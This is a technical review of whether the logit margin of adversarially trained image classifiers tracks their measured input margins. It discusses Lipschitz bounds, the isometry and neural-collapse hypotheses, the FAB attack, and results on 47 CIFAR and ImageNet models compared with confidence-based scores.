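Adversarial training tends to make a network smoother, so small changes to the input have less effect on its output. It is tempting to assume that smoothness keeps the two margins in step. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Suppose that L bounds the gap between any two logits in this way. At the nearest point where the label changes, the predicted class's lead over the new class has fallen from at least d_out to zero. The input has moved only d_in, so

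d_out(x) ≤ L · d_in(x)

If L instead bounds the Euclidean change in the whole list of logits, a factor of √2 appears. Kalita and Singh prove that for any classifier and any alteration of an image, if the label flips, the logit margin is at most √2 times the length of the change in the logits. A flip requires closing the gap between the winning logit and a rival, and the shortest change that does this lowers the winning logit and raises the rival by equal amounts. For a gap of 2, each moves by 1, so the change has length √2.

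Tsuzuku and colleagues combine the same inequality with a Lipschitz constant L to show that no ℓ2 change smaller than d_out/(√2·L) can change the predicted label. They also give a version that uses only the feature extractor's constant, where the guaranteed distance is the feature margin divided by that constant.

These bounds can certify that an input is robust, but they don't put inputs in order. P, Q and R satisfy d_out ≤ L · d_in with L = 127.5:

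| Input | Input margin | Logit margin | Logit margin ÷ input margin | Distance guaranteed by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4/255 | 1 | 63.75 | 2/255 |
| Q | 6/255 | 3 | 127.5 | 6/255 |
| R | 10/255 | 2 | 51 | 4/255 |

Every guarantee in the last column is correct, since none exceeds the true input margin. But R still ranks below Q by guarantee, as it does by logit margin, because dividing every logit margin by the same L doesn't change their order.

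The bound guarantees that an input with a high logit margin is some distance from the boundary, but an input with a low margin could be at any distance, because the logits may change very slowly around it. Elsayed and colleagues approximate the input margin by dividing the gap between two logits by the dual norm of its gradient, which measures how steeply the gap changes. The logit margin leaves out this division, so it orders inputs correctly only if the slope is similar enough across inputs that no pair is reversed. The fourth column of the table shows that the average slope on the way to the boundary is two and a half times as steep for Q as for R.

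If there were also a lower bound, so that ℓ · d_in ≤ d_out ≤ L · d_in for every input, ranking by d_out would correctly order any two inputs whose input margins differ by more than a factor of L/ℓ. For P, Q and R, this factor is 127.5/51 = 2.5. The input margins of Q and R differ by a factor of only 1.67, so the swap is consistent with these bounds.

*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) uses a similar pair of bounds on the features themselves. The upper bound keeps the features from changing too much in response to meaningless changes in pixels, and the lower bound keeps different inputs from having the same features. Together they push the feature extractor towards an approximate isometry, a mapping that roughly preserves distances.

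Ngnawé and colleagues conclude that neither Lipschitz smoothness nor robustness implies margin consistency. Their measurements support the claim about robustness. One CIFAR-10 model with 63.9% robust accuracy had a τ of 0.43, while another with 36.9% had a τ of 0.75.

### The isometry hypothesis

The theorem doesn't establish that any trained network is margin-consistent. In practice, 30 of the 32 adversarially trained CIFAR models that Ngnawé and colleagues tested came fairly close, with τ between 0.68 and 0.85. Their explanation for this is a conjecture. They suggest that the feature extractor behaves locally like an isometry, up to a scaling factor κ:

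‖x − x′‖ = κ · ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

Suppose the feature extractor h preserves distances up to a scale factor κ, at least for movements perpendicular to the decision boundary. Let x′ be the closest point to x at which the label changes, and let z′ be the closest point to z = h(x) on the boundary in feature space. Then h should map x′ to z′, so the input margin is κ times the feature margin. If the weight vectors are also equally spaced, at distance C from each other, the input margin is κ/C times the logit margin, and the model is margin-consistent.

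For the logit margin to rank inputs by distance, κ must be about the same for every input. If an extractor preserved distances around each image but at a different scale for each one, the ranking could still be wrong. P, Q and R would be consistent with such an extractor, with κ/C equal to 4/255, 2/255 and 5/255 respectively.

The claim that h(x′) = z′ is also doubtful. Ngnawé and colleagues derive it from the fact that a local isometry is one-to-one. But no continuous mapping into fewer dimensions can preserve every distance, even within a small neighbourhood, and a standard ResNet-18, one of the architectures they tested, maps the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image to 512 last-layer features. The mapping could still preserve distances perpendicular to the boundary, but then z′ might not correspond to any image near x. If it doesn't, the features have to move further than the feature margin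 before the label changes.

To test the idea, Ngnawé and colleagues used an attack to find, for each test image, a nearby image that the model labels differently, then measured the distance between the two images' features. If the hypothesis is right, this feature distance should track both the input margin and the logit margin. It did so to varying degrees across 19 CIFAR-10 models, with τ ranging from 0.49 to 0.83 for the input margin and from 0.46 to 0.82 for the logit margin. The two models with poor margin consistency had the two lowest values for both margins, as expected under the hypothesis.

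These correlations are suggestive, but they don't show that distances are preserved. τ can be high even if the scale changes steadily with distance. Part of the second correlation would also arise anyway, because the features of a label-flipping image lie on or beyond the boundary, so the feature distance can't be smaller than the feature margin. On five of the 19 models, the two margins agreed with each other better than either agreed with the feature distance, which is the reverse of what one would expect if the feature distance were the main link between them. A more direct test would compare the feature distance with the exact feature margin for each image, since the two should be almost equal if h(x′) is close to z′.

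Another approach would be to train for isometry and see whether τ rises. *Isometric Representations in Neural Networks Improve Robustness* (2022) describes a suitable method, which preserves local distances among inputs of the same class from layer to layer while letting the classes move apart. In simulations on MNIST's handwritten digits, this made networks harder to attack. However, the experiment measured robustness, which can improve even if margin consistency does not.

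### Neural collapse

Ngnawé and colleagues worry that long training could destroy margin consistency. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), Papyan, Han and Donoho studied what happens when developers keep training a classifier after it stops making mistakes on its training data. Across three architectures and seven data sets, they observed a pattern they called neural collapse. The features of all the training images in a class converge towards their average, the class mean. The class means become equally long and equally far apart, and the weight vectors line up with them. The network then in effect chooses the class with the nearest mean.

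Collapse would make the first step from logits to images exact, because equally spaced weight vectors make the logit margin proportional to the feature margin. But the second step would fail, because all images of a dog would have the same features and therefore the same logit margin, however close each one is to a change of label. In a fully collapsed network with equal biases, the symmetry between classes would give every image the same score, so any threshold would flag all of them or none.

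Partial collapse need not be so harmful, because margin consistency depends on the order of the logit margins, not their size. If all the margins lay between 9.99 and 10.01 but were in the same order as the distances, τ would still be 1. Ngnawé and colleagues note that collapse is never quite complete in practice and argue that the small remaining differences from the class mean carry the information about distance. It is an open question whether those differences stay in the right order as training continues.

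The risk also looks smaller for new inputs than for training images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared the spread of features within classes to the spread between classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the features of the training images collapsed, but those of the test images did not. They argue that the strongest form of collapse on test data is implausible because it would require even a network trained on ten images to send every new image to the right class mean. They also found that larger training sets led to less collapse on training images but more on test images, so models trained on very large data sets may deserve a closer look.

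Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, repeated these measurements on adversarially trained networks, where fragility scores are most useful. They trained two architectures for 400 epochs (passes through the training set), long enough to reach perfect training accuracy even on attacked images. Standard adversarial training produced collapse on both clean and attacked training images, although the attacked ones were more spread out. Test images showed even less sign of collapse than after ordinary training. TRADES, a variant that trains on clean images and penalises changes in the output under attack, didn't produce collapse even on the training images.

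If collapse were already harming the logit margin, we might expect TRADES models to have higher margin consistency than models from standard adversarial training. Ngnawé and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 trained with each method and found a τ of 0.74 for TRADES and 0.75 for the standard method. This is only weak evidence against such harm, because both models may have stopped training before the late phase in which collapse appears.

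Su and colleagues' results also suggest that the isometry hypothesis describes ordinarily trained networks poorly. In collapsed networks of this kind, changes of at most 8/255 to an image moved its features from near one class mean to near another, while training images of the same class that looked quite different had nearly identical features. Such a feature extractor greatly stretches some distances and almost erases others. After standard adversarial training, the features of attacked training images stayed near their original class mean. This fits the hypothesis better but doesn't show that the scale is constant.

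One could test the worry about collapse directly by saving copies of an adversarially trained model throughout a long training run and calculating τ for each copy on the same held-out images. Training images would be a poor substitute because their features collapse more than those of the new inputs an operator wants to score.

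## Testing the logit margin against measured distances

An operator can check whether the logit margin works on a particular model by comparing it with distances measured by an attack. The comparison can take hours of computing, but the operator needs to run it only once per model version. Ngnawé and colleagues ran it on 47 adversarially trained image classifiers, so the operator also has published results to compare with.

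### The procedure for one model

1. Fix the norm and the perturbation budget ε.
2. Draw a random sample of inputs that the model did not train on and that resemble the ones it will receive in use.
3. Run a minimum-norm attack on each input, with no limit on the size of the change, and record the smallest label-flipping change as the measured input margin.
4. Label an input fragile if its measured margin is at most ε, and robust otherwise.
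5. Compute τ between the logit margins and the measured margins, then use the labels to compute AUROC and FPR@95.

The attack in step 3 has no size limit because computing τ requires a distance for every input, including the robust ones. An attack confined to the budget would fail on those inputs without measuring their distances. Removing the limit also lets the tester change ε later and relabel the sample without attacking it again.

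The procedure doesn't require true labels, but attack software often takes them as input. If the tester supplies the true label of a misclassified image, the software may record the existing mistake as a successful attack at distance zero. The image then looks like the most fragile in the sample, even if no small change would alter the prediction. Supplying the predicted label avoids this.

Ngnawé and colleagues attacked all 10,000 test images in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A smaller sample may be enough to estimate τ, since their estimates changed little across random subsets of different sizes. FPR@95 is less stable because its threshold depends on a few images. In a sample with 200 fragile and 300 robust images, the threshold is set to miss at most ten fragile ones. Even with a fixed threshold, a measured false-alarm rate of 20% on 300 robust images has a margin of error of about ±4.5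 percentage points.

### How FAB searches for the nearest boundary

Ngnawé and colleagues measured distances with the Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. Croce and Hein (2019) designed FAB so that users don't have to tune a step size (*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*).

At each iteration, FAB approximates the network by a linear classifier, using the gradients of the logits at the current point. The margin formula for linear classifiers then gives the distance to each approximate boundary. FAB picks the nearest boundary and finds the closest point on it with every pixel value in the allowed range.

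An attack that only repeated this step would soon cross a boundary, but perhaps a long way from the original image. FAB therefore projects both the current point x_t and the original image x₀ onto the approximate boundary, and moves to a weighted average of the two results:

x_{t+1} = (1 − α) · P(x_t) + α · P(x₀)

Here P is the projection, and α is a weight that Croce and Hein capped at 0.1 for CIFAR-10. The second term keeps the search near the original image. The step goes 5% further than the formula gives, which helps the attack cross the boundary. When the label flips, FAB records the distance, moves a tenth of the way back towards x₀ and continues searching. It finishes with a short search along the line between the original and the closest image it has found with a flipped label.

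Suppose an input is a single number t, starting at 0, and the winning class leads by 2 − t − t². The label flips at t = 1, so the input margin is 1. At the start, the lead has a slope of −1, and the linear approximation puts the boundary at t = 2. The label does flip there, so an attack that stopped at its first success would record a margin of 2, twice the true one. FAB instead moves back to t = 1.8, where the slope is −4.6, and the new approximation puts the boundary at about 1.14. Another round gives 1.0002. These figures leave out the extra 5%.

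In an image with thousands of pixel values, FAB can also stop at a boundary that isn't the nearest one, so it can restart from random points around the original image. Croce and Hein report that FAB with ten restarts took 1,209 s on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. At that speed, a 10,000-image test set would take about 3.4 hours.

Computing the gradient of every logit is slow when a model has many classes. A targeted version of FAB uses the boundary with one other class at a time, usually starting with the class with the second-highest logit, and repeats the search for other likely classes.

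### When a weak attack mislabels inputs

Because attack distances are upper bounds, the procedure may label a fragile image as robust, but never the reverse.

Some attacks often overestimate robustness. Croce and Hein tested MNIST and CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ and compared each attack's estimate of robust accuracy with the lowest estimate from any attack. DeepFool, an older and faster method that stops at its first success, gave estimates that were 14.6 percentage points too high on average. FAB's estimates were too high by an average of 2.0 points with ten restarts and 1.3 points with a hundred, but its largest error with a hundred restarts was 17.1 points.

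Errors can be far larger on models with masked gradients, where an attack that follows the gradients misses changes that would flip the label. Croce and Hein tested a ResNet-110 that had not been adversarially trained. PGD with the cross-entropy loss left its accuracy at 90.2%, while FAB reduced it to 0.3%. When they divided the logits by a million, which changes no predictions, PGD reduced accuracy to between 2.5% and 12.9%, depending on the step size. Rescaling the logits doesn't affect FAB because it changes the gap and its gradient by the same factor. Other kinds of masking can still defeat FAB, which failed completely on the network with a discontinuous activation function.

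Mislabeled images can make the logit margin look either worse or better than it is. Suppose that a sample has 400 fragile and 600 robust images, and that the threshold flags 380 of the fragile ones and 60 of the robust ones. The true FPR@95 is 10%. If the attack misses one fragile image in ten at random, 38 correctly flagged images now count as false alarms, and FPR@95 appears to be 98/640, or 15.3%. But if the attack misses exactly the 20 fragile images that the threshold also missed, those images count as robust images correctly left unflagged, and FPR@95 appears to be below 10%. The second pattern is more dangerous, and it could arise if a feature of the model both inflates some logit margins and causes the attack to fail.

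As a check, Ngnawé and colleagues compared the share of images that were correctly labeled and had a measured margin above 8/255 with the robust accuracy from AutoAttack. The two figures differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points for the CIFAR-10 models and 0.48 points for the CIFAR-100 models. They consider this difference reasonable, and it probably is for most of the models.

An average can hide one bad case, though. When Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, they ran untargeted FAB, the version Ngnawé and colleagues used, on four of the same CIFAR-10 models. On three, robust accuracy was 0.5 to 1.1 points higher under FAB than under AutoAttack. On the fourth, which Ngnawé and colleagues call DI0, it was 47.18% under FAB and 41.44% under AutoAttack, a gap of 5.7 points. Targeted FAB reduced that gap to 1.0 point. DI0 also has the lowest τ of all 47 models, so the quality of its labels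 matters more than for most models.

The check also covers only one budget. If FAB measures a margin of 20/255 for an image whose true margin is 12/255, the label at 8/255 is still correct, but τ may be wrong. A tester can run AutoAttack at ε on every image still labeled robust after FAB and relabel any that it successfully attacks. For more accurate distances, the tester can run several minimum-norm attacks and keep the smallest change found for each image.

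### Results on 47 models

Ngnawé and colleagues took most of their models from RobustBench and trained a few themselves. They tested 19 CIFAR-10 and 13 CIFAR-100 models under ℓ∞, ten CIFAR-10 models under ℓ2, and five ImageNet models under ℓ∞. The ImageNet tests used only 1,000 images. The table gives strong, typical and weak results from each group, using the paper's codes for the models.

| Data and budget | Model | τ | AUROC | FPR@95 | Robust accuracy |
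|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | AD10 | 0.82 | 0.979 | 13.3% | 51.1% |
| | MD0 | 0.75 | 0.954 | 23.2% | 36.9% |
| | DM0 | 0.71 | 0.943 | 32.8% | 57.3% |
| | XU80 | 0.43 | 0.833 | 83.4% | 63.9% |
| | DI0 | 0.28 | 0.675 | 82.6% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | RA11 | 0.85 | 0.980 | 12.4% | 28.9% |
| | AD21 | 0.84 | 0.975 | 16.0% | 27.7% |
| | HE1 | 0.74 | 0.944 | 30.4% | 28.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | RA102 | 0.80 | 0.990 | 5.5% | 76.2% |
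| | EN02 | 0.75 | 0.969 | 13.3% | 69.2% |
| | DI02 | 0.66 | 0.959 | 21.9% | 66.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | SAI1 | 0.74 | 0.950 | 24.9% | 35.0% |
| | WOI0 | 0.78 | 0.963 | 25.7% | 26.2% |
| | SSI0 | 0.63 | 0.910 | 36.5% | 48.1% |

On 45 of the 47 models, the logit margin ranks images well for a score that takes a single subtraction. If we ignore ties, the first group's median τ of 0.74 means that 87% of pairs are in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure is 92.5% for RA11 but only 64% for DI0.

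A perfect score would have an FPR@95 of zero, and a random one would have 95%, because it would flag robust and fragile images at the same rate. XU80 and DI0 are therefore only slightly better than random on this measure. A plot in the published version of the paper shows somewhat different values, 85.4% for XU80 and 76.4% for DI0, but the logit margin would still be unusable on both models.

The ImageNet results show that the method can work on larger photographs and a thousand classes, but they are too imprecise to rank the models. Of the ImageNet models, SAI0 has an FPR@95 of 29.3% and SAI1 has 24.9%, but with a few hundred robust images per model, chance alone could produce that gap.

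SSI0, the weakest ImageNet model, is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. DM0, which has the highest FPR@95 on CIFAR-10 apart from the two failures, is also a vision transformer. The other two transformers in the study, one on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100, also had more false alarms than the median for their groups. Four models are too few to show that the architecture is responsible, and these were all trained differently from their neighbours in the table, but an operator with a transformer has extra reason to run the test.

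Ngnawé and colleagues also varied the budget for AD10 and RA11, and AUROC stayed high. At budgets below 2/255 or above 16/255, one of the two groups of images became too small for a fair comparison. AD10 and RA11 have the highest τ of the models on their data sets, so the result may not extend to models with lower τ.

### How a high AUROC can hide false alarms

On DM0, catching 95% of the fragile images means also flagging a third of the robust ones, even though its AUROC of 0.943 is excellent by the usual standards. With 4,000 fragile and 6,000 robust images, that would be 3,800 correct flags and almost 2,000 false alarms.

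Many of the pairs that count towards AUROC are easy to rank, because one image is very close to a boundary and the other is far away. FPR@95 depends on the hard cases, so it can differ between two models with nearly the same AUROC. AL0 and TR0, both ResNet-18 networks trained by Ngnawé and colleagues, have AUROCs of 0.947 and 0.946, but their FPR@95 values are 24.9% and 30.9%.

τ is not a substitute for FPR@95 either. Three models with a τ of 0.74 had an FPR@95 of 8.0% (CIFAR-10 under ℓ2), 17.6% (CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞) and 24.9% (ImageNet). τ counts every misordered pair, including pairs whose distances are both well within the budget, where the order doesn't affect which images count as fragile. The ℓ2 models may do better partly because their budget is easier to withstand. Their robust accuracy is between 66% and 84%, so the fragile images are mostly the extreme cases. This explanation is likely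 but not certain, because the ℓ2 group also contains different models.

AUPR is the least useful measure for comparing models, because its chance level changes with the share of fragile images. RI1, a CIFAR-100 model with 19% robust accuracy, has an AUPR of 0.991, while AU02, an ℓ2 model with 73% robust accuracy, has 0.874. But the logit margin works about equally well on both, with AUROCs of 0.966 and 0.956 and FPR@95 of 18.1% and 19.3%.

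Some false alarms matter less than others. At a budget of 8/255, an image with a measured margin of 8.5/255 counts as robust, but a better attack might flip it within the budget. The score works if most false alarms are this close to the budget, since they result from the sharp cutoff between the groups, but its ranking is poor if many have margins of 20/255. The published tables don't separate the two cases, but a tester can do so by listing the measured margins of the falsely flagged images.

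### Robust accuracy does not predict consistency

The results don't support skipping the test for models with high robust accuracy. Among the CIFAR-100 models, RI1 has the lowest robust accuracy (19.0%) and CU81 has the highest (39.2%), but both have a τ of 0.83. On CIFAR-10, CU80 has the highest robust accuracy (67.7%), but its τ of 0.73 is slightly below that of MD0, the model with the lowest robust accuracy.

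Architecture also doesn't determine how well the logit margin tracks measured distance. PA20, which has a τ of 0.78 and an FPR@95 of 14.4%, is a WideResNet-28-10 like XU80. Among the ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, τ ranges from 0.68 to 0.82. Differences in training, including the training data, seem to account for much of the variation, so a developer who retrains a model should repeat the test even if the architecture stays the same.

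Ngnawé and colleagues also tried to estimate robust accuracy from logit margins. They attacked a small random subset of the test images and chose the logit-margin threshold that best reproduced the subset's robust accuracy. They then counted the correctly labeled images above that threshold in the whole test set. With 300 attacked images, the average error was below 2 percentage points for most models, though the estimates for XU80 and DI0 were poor.

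Most of the saving comes from attacking a sample instead of the whole test set. For a model with 30% to 50% robust accuracy, attacking 300 random images and reporting the share that survive would give an average error of a little over 2 points. The logit margins do add information about the other 9,700 images.

### Why two models fail

Ngnawé and colleagues credit DI0 to two different sources. Their main results table credits Wu and colleagues, who published a method based on perturbing a network's weights during training, but the text and a later table correctly credit Ding and colleagues. Croce and Hein tested the CIFAR-10 model from Ding and colleagues and recorded 84.36% accuracy on unmodified images and 41.44% under AutoAttack, the same figures that Ngnawé and colleagues list for DI0.

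The correction shows that both failures involve models trained to enlarge their input margins. Ding and colleagues designed MMA training to maximise these margins directly. Xu and colleagues used FAB to find the nearest boundary points while training XU80. Most adversarial training instead attacks images within a fixed budget and doesn't measure how far each one is from a boundary.

Training on input margins can plausibly break their correlation with logit margins. Such training pushes the boundary away from an image, but it may let the slope of the logits between the image and the boundary vary more from image to image.

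Other models in the study make this explanation less certain. DI02, the ℓ2 model from Ding and colleagues, has the same architecture as DI0, yet its τ is 0.66 and its FPR@95 is 21.9%. Both values are the worst among the ten ℓ2 models, but the logit margin is still useful for DI02. RA11 and RA102 come from a method that works in the opposite direction, reducing margins its designers considered excessive, and they have the lowest FPR@95 in their groups. So if margin-based training causes the problem, the damage depends on how the method changes the margins, and perhaps on the norm. A fair test would train the same network several times with and without the margin objective and compare τ.

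We can rule out unequal distances between the classes' weight vectors as the main cause. When Ngnawé and colleagues replaced the logit margin with the exact feature margin, τ rose only from 0.28 to 0.32 for DI0 and from 0.43 to 0.45 for XU80. FPR@95 stayed above 80% for both.

Ngnawé and colleagues measured feature distances to test the isometry hypothesis, and their results suggest that the two models fail in different ways. For XU80, τ is 0.49 between input margin and feature distance and 0.64 between feature distance and logit margin, so more of the order is lost between the image and its features. For DI0 the values are 0.57 and 0.46, so the weaker correlation is between feature distance and logit margin. The features still hold some of the missing information, since a small extra network trained on them recovers part of the correct ranking for both models.

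Errors in the measured distances could also contribute, especially for DI0. If Ngnawé and colleagues' attack missed as many fragile images on this model as Croce and Hein's untargeted FAB did, it missed about 574 of the 10,000. Even if all of them were counted as false alarms, correcting the labels would only reduce FPR@95 from 82.6% to roughly 80%, so bad labels at 8/255 can't explain the failure on that measure. The effect on τ is harder to bound because it depends on how large the errors are across the whole range of distances.

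Some of the margins measured for XU80 may be too large. Its training used FAB to find boundary points, and the test also used FAB to measure distances, so the training may have moved the boundary away mainly in the places where FAB searches. Repeating the measurement with a different minimum-norm attack would show whether this happened.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated these measurements independently, on the same models or on new ones. The evidence linking logit margins to distances measured by attacks therefore comes mainly from one research group and one attack. The tested models are also no longer the most robust available. The highest robust accuracy among the CIFAR-10 models tested under ℓ∞ is 67.7%, about six points below the best adversarially trained model on the April 2026 leaderboard.

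The closest recent work, by Kalita and Singh, compares logit margins with label flips under six mild changes: rotation, brightness, contrast, blur, Gaussian noise and JPEG compression. They set a logit-margin threshold by measuring how far such changes move the logits of a separate set of images, and declare any image above it safe. The method limits the probability that an image is both declared safe and flipped by one of the changes, and this limit held in all 84 runs. The result supports using a high logit margin as a sign of stability, but an attacker would search for the worst direction in which to change each image, and the six changes don't test that. An image can keep its label under all of them and still be easy to attack.

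Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large logit margin at a point while its logits change arbitrarily steeply nearby. They conclude that a margin measured at a single point can miss instability around it.

The theorem is correct but does not establish whether the label flips. If the winning class leads by 10 + 0.1 · sin(1000t), the slope reaches 100, but the lead never falls below 9.9. If the lead is 10 − 1000|t|, the margin at t = 0 is also 10, but the label flips after a change of only 0.01. The theorem covers both cases, though only the second input is fragile at a small budget. It also shows only that such classifiers exist. How often real models contain inputs of the second kind has to be measured, and on most of the 47 models they were too rare to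 make the ranking unreliable.

*Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) includes a theorem that relates the logit margin, divided by a local Lipschitz constant, to the radius within which a prediction is stable. The constant accounts for the slope around each input.

After the five steps, a tester can look for uneven slopes by dividing each image's logit margin by its measured input margin. If τ is low and the slopes vary widely, the tester should first run stronger attacks on the images with the lowest slopes, since a measured distance that is too large makes the slope look too small. If the distances don't change, the variation comes from the model itself, and the operator needs a different score.

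## Softmax confidence and other confidence measures as scores

When the logit margin ranks a model's inputs badly, an operator might instead score them by the model's confidence in each prediction. Maximum softmax probability measures this from the same logits, with almost no extra computation. Kalita and Singh list it and the logit margin among the usual single-pass confidence measures, along with entropy and the energy score, and note that more elaborate methods rarely beat these measures at detecting wrong predictions. There is much less evidence on how well these measures detect fragile inputs.

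### Where confidence and the logit margin disagree

The logit margin is the predicted class's lead over its closest rival. Maximum softmax probability depends on its lead over every other class. If g_j is the lead over class j, then

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−g_j))

where the sum runs over all the other classes. A rival that is far behind adds almost nothing to the sum, but several close rivals together can lower the confidence considerably.

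Suppose a model has three classes. For input A, the top logit is 2 higher than each of the other two. For input B, the top logit is 1.5 higher than the second and so much higher than the third that the third has a negligible effect on confidence. B is more fragile by logit margin, but A is more fragile by confidence, because its confidence is 0.787 and B's is 0.818.

Developers often adjust confidence by dividing every logit by a positive number, the temperature, before applying softmax. This never changes the predicted label. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every lead, which reverses the order of A and B by confidence:

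| Score | Input A | Input B | More fragile input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin, temperature 1 | 2 | 1.5 | B |
| Logit margin, temperature 0.5 | 4 | 3 | B |
| Confidence, temperature 1 | 0.787 | 0.818 | A |
| Confidence, temperature 0.5 | 0.965 | 0.953 | B |

Temperature scaling can change the ranking of inputs by maximum softmax probability when there are three classes, as A and B show. Kalita and Singh write that it leaves the ranking unchanged, which is true with two classes, where confidence depends only on the difference between the two logits.

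Confidence and logit margin can rank two inputs differently only if the inputs' margins differ by less than ln(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. This limit is 2.2 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. It holds because the log-odds of the confidence p, ln(p/(1 − p)), can't exceed the margin or fall more than ln(K − 1) below it. For a given margin, the log-odds are lowest when all the other classes have equal logits and highest when one of them has nearly all the remaining probability. At temperature T, the limit is T · ln(K − 1), so lowering the temperature brings the two rankings closer together. The margins of A and B differ by 0.5, so the two scores can rank them differently at temperature 1, where the limit is 0.69, but not at temperature 0.5, where it is 0.35.

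This limit matters less for models with larger logits. Ngnawé and colleagues list the logit-margin threshold that catches 95% of the fragile images on each model. For the CIFAR-10 model AD10 it is 1.20, and an image with that margin could have a confidence anywhere from 0.27 to 0.77. For MD0 the threshold is 11.04, which corresponds to a confidence between 0.99986 and 0.99998. A difference of 2.2 matters less at that scale, so confidence and logit margin should agree more closely on MD0. Rounding then becomes the bigger problem, because standard 16-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds every confidence in that range to exactly 1.

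An operator who sees only probabilities can still recover the logit margin. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the top two probabilities equals the logit margin divided by the temperature. This works only if the service returns both probabilities with enough decimal places.

### Entropy and the energy score

Entropy measures how widely a model's probability is spread across the classes:

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

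The entropy of the softmax probabilities is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same share. Suppose input C has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two classes, while input D has 0.6 for one class and 0.1 for each of four others. Both have a confidence of 0.6. D looks more fragile by entropy (1.23, compared with 0.67 for C), but C looks more fragile by logit margin (0.41, compared with 1.79 for D). C is the better guess if the logits change at similar rates around both inputs, because an attacker has to cross only one boundary.

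Raina and Gales tested entropy only indirectly, by using it to choose which images to attack during adversarial training. Choosing images with a learned fragility detector produced a more robust model than using entropy, whatever share of the images they used.

The energy score is

E = −ln Σ e^(f_k)

and a lower energy means higher confidence. Unlike the other measures, it depends on the overall level of the logits as well as the gaps between them. If input A has logits of 2, 0 and 0, its energy is −2.24. Input B could have logits of 1.5, 0 and −20, with an energy of −1.70, or 11.5, 10 and −10, with an energy of −11.70. B looks more fragile than A in the first case and far less fragile in the second, although its logit margin and softmax probabilities are the same in both. Researchers mostly use the energy score to spot inputs unlike the training data. Since a label flips when a gap closes,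 whatever the level of the logits, there is little reason to expect energy to track distance unless training happens to link the two.

### Confidence on ordinarily trained models

Raina and Gales ran the main direct test of confidence as a fragility score, using ordinarily trained CIFAR networks. They labelled an image robust if the target network's confidence was above one threshold, and attackable if it was below another. They then compared these labels with distances measured by an attack. For each task, they report the F1 score at the best threshold, where F1 is 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and recall R.

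| Attack used to measure distance | Data set | F1 for attackable images | F1 for robust images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | CIFAR-10 | 0.693 | 0.501 |
| One gradient step | CIFAR-100 | 0.845 | 0.134 |
| PGD | CIFAR-10 | 0.694 | 0.195 |
| PGD | CIFAR-100 | 0.886 | 0.088 |

F1 depends heavily on how common each kind of image is, which may partly explain why confidence seems good at finding attackable images and poor at finding robust ones. Flagging every image gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the group's share s of the images, so F1 is 2s/(1 + s). If 73% of CIFAR-100 images were attackable, flagging every image would score 0.845 without any information about individual images. By the same formula, robust images make up at most about 7% of CIFAR-100 in the one-step test, since otherwise flagging every image would have beaten 0.134.

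The rarity of robust images doesn't fully explain the low score. On the same CIFAR-100 images, the learned detector had an F1 of 0.385, although it had no access to the target network. The average confidence of three other networks also did slightly better than the target's confidence, at 0.161. But on CIFAR-10, the target's confidence scored 0.501 and the learned detector 0.435. Raina and Gales conclude that uncertainty is an inadequate proxy for distance to a decision boundary, which their CIFAR-100 results support much better than their CIFAR-10 results. They didn't test the logit margin, so their results don't show whether it would have done better on these networks.

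### Stability under random noise

A second negative result comes from *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024), which studied how often an image keeps its label under random Gaussian noise. This measure averages over changes in all directions, whereas an attacker looks for the worst change of a given size.

Fragility to attack and fragility to random noise can rank inputs differently. Suppose a linear classifier's boundaries with two rival classes are at right angles, and moving an input one unit towards a boundary reduces its lead over that rival by 1. Input A is 2 units from both boundaries, while input B is 1.5 from one and far from the other. B is easier to attack because its nearest boundary is closer. But under noise with a standard deviation of 2 in each direction, A keeps its label 71% of the time and B 77%, because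 the noise can push A across either boundary. With a standard deviation of 1, A keeps its label 95.5% of the time and B 93.3%, so B is more fragile to both attack and noise.

Confidence also takes every rival class into account, so it may measure robustness to random noise better than robustness to deliberate attack. Han and colleagues prove that it exactly matches their approximate formula for stability in one special case. The classifier must be linear, the predicted class's weight vector must be equally distant from each rival's, and the temperature must equal that distance times the standard deviation of the noise. A similar condition makes the logit margin proportional to the feature margin.

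In a deep network, the logits change faster around some inputs than others, and neither confidence nor the logit margin accounts for this. Asante and colleagues' theorem about large logit margins applies to confidence too, because under the theorem the loss at the same point can also be arbitrarily small, which means the confidence can be arbitrarily close to 1.

Han and colleagues compared confidence with stability on ResNet-18 networks and found no strong correlation after ordinary training. The correlation grew as they made the networks more robust, but it remained mild. They increased robustness by penalising large gradients rather than by adversarial training, so the result may not carry over to the models on which the logit margin does well.

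Their most striking result comes from an indirect test. For each CIFAR-10 class, they used a fast estimate of stability to pick the 25 most stable and 25 least stable images, 500 in all. They trained a small network on 90% of these images to predict each one's group from the picture alone, and it was right on 92% of the rest. When they chose the groups by highest and lowest confidence instead, a network of the same design was right on 58%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 74% for the stability groups and 55% for the confidence groups.

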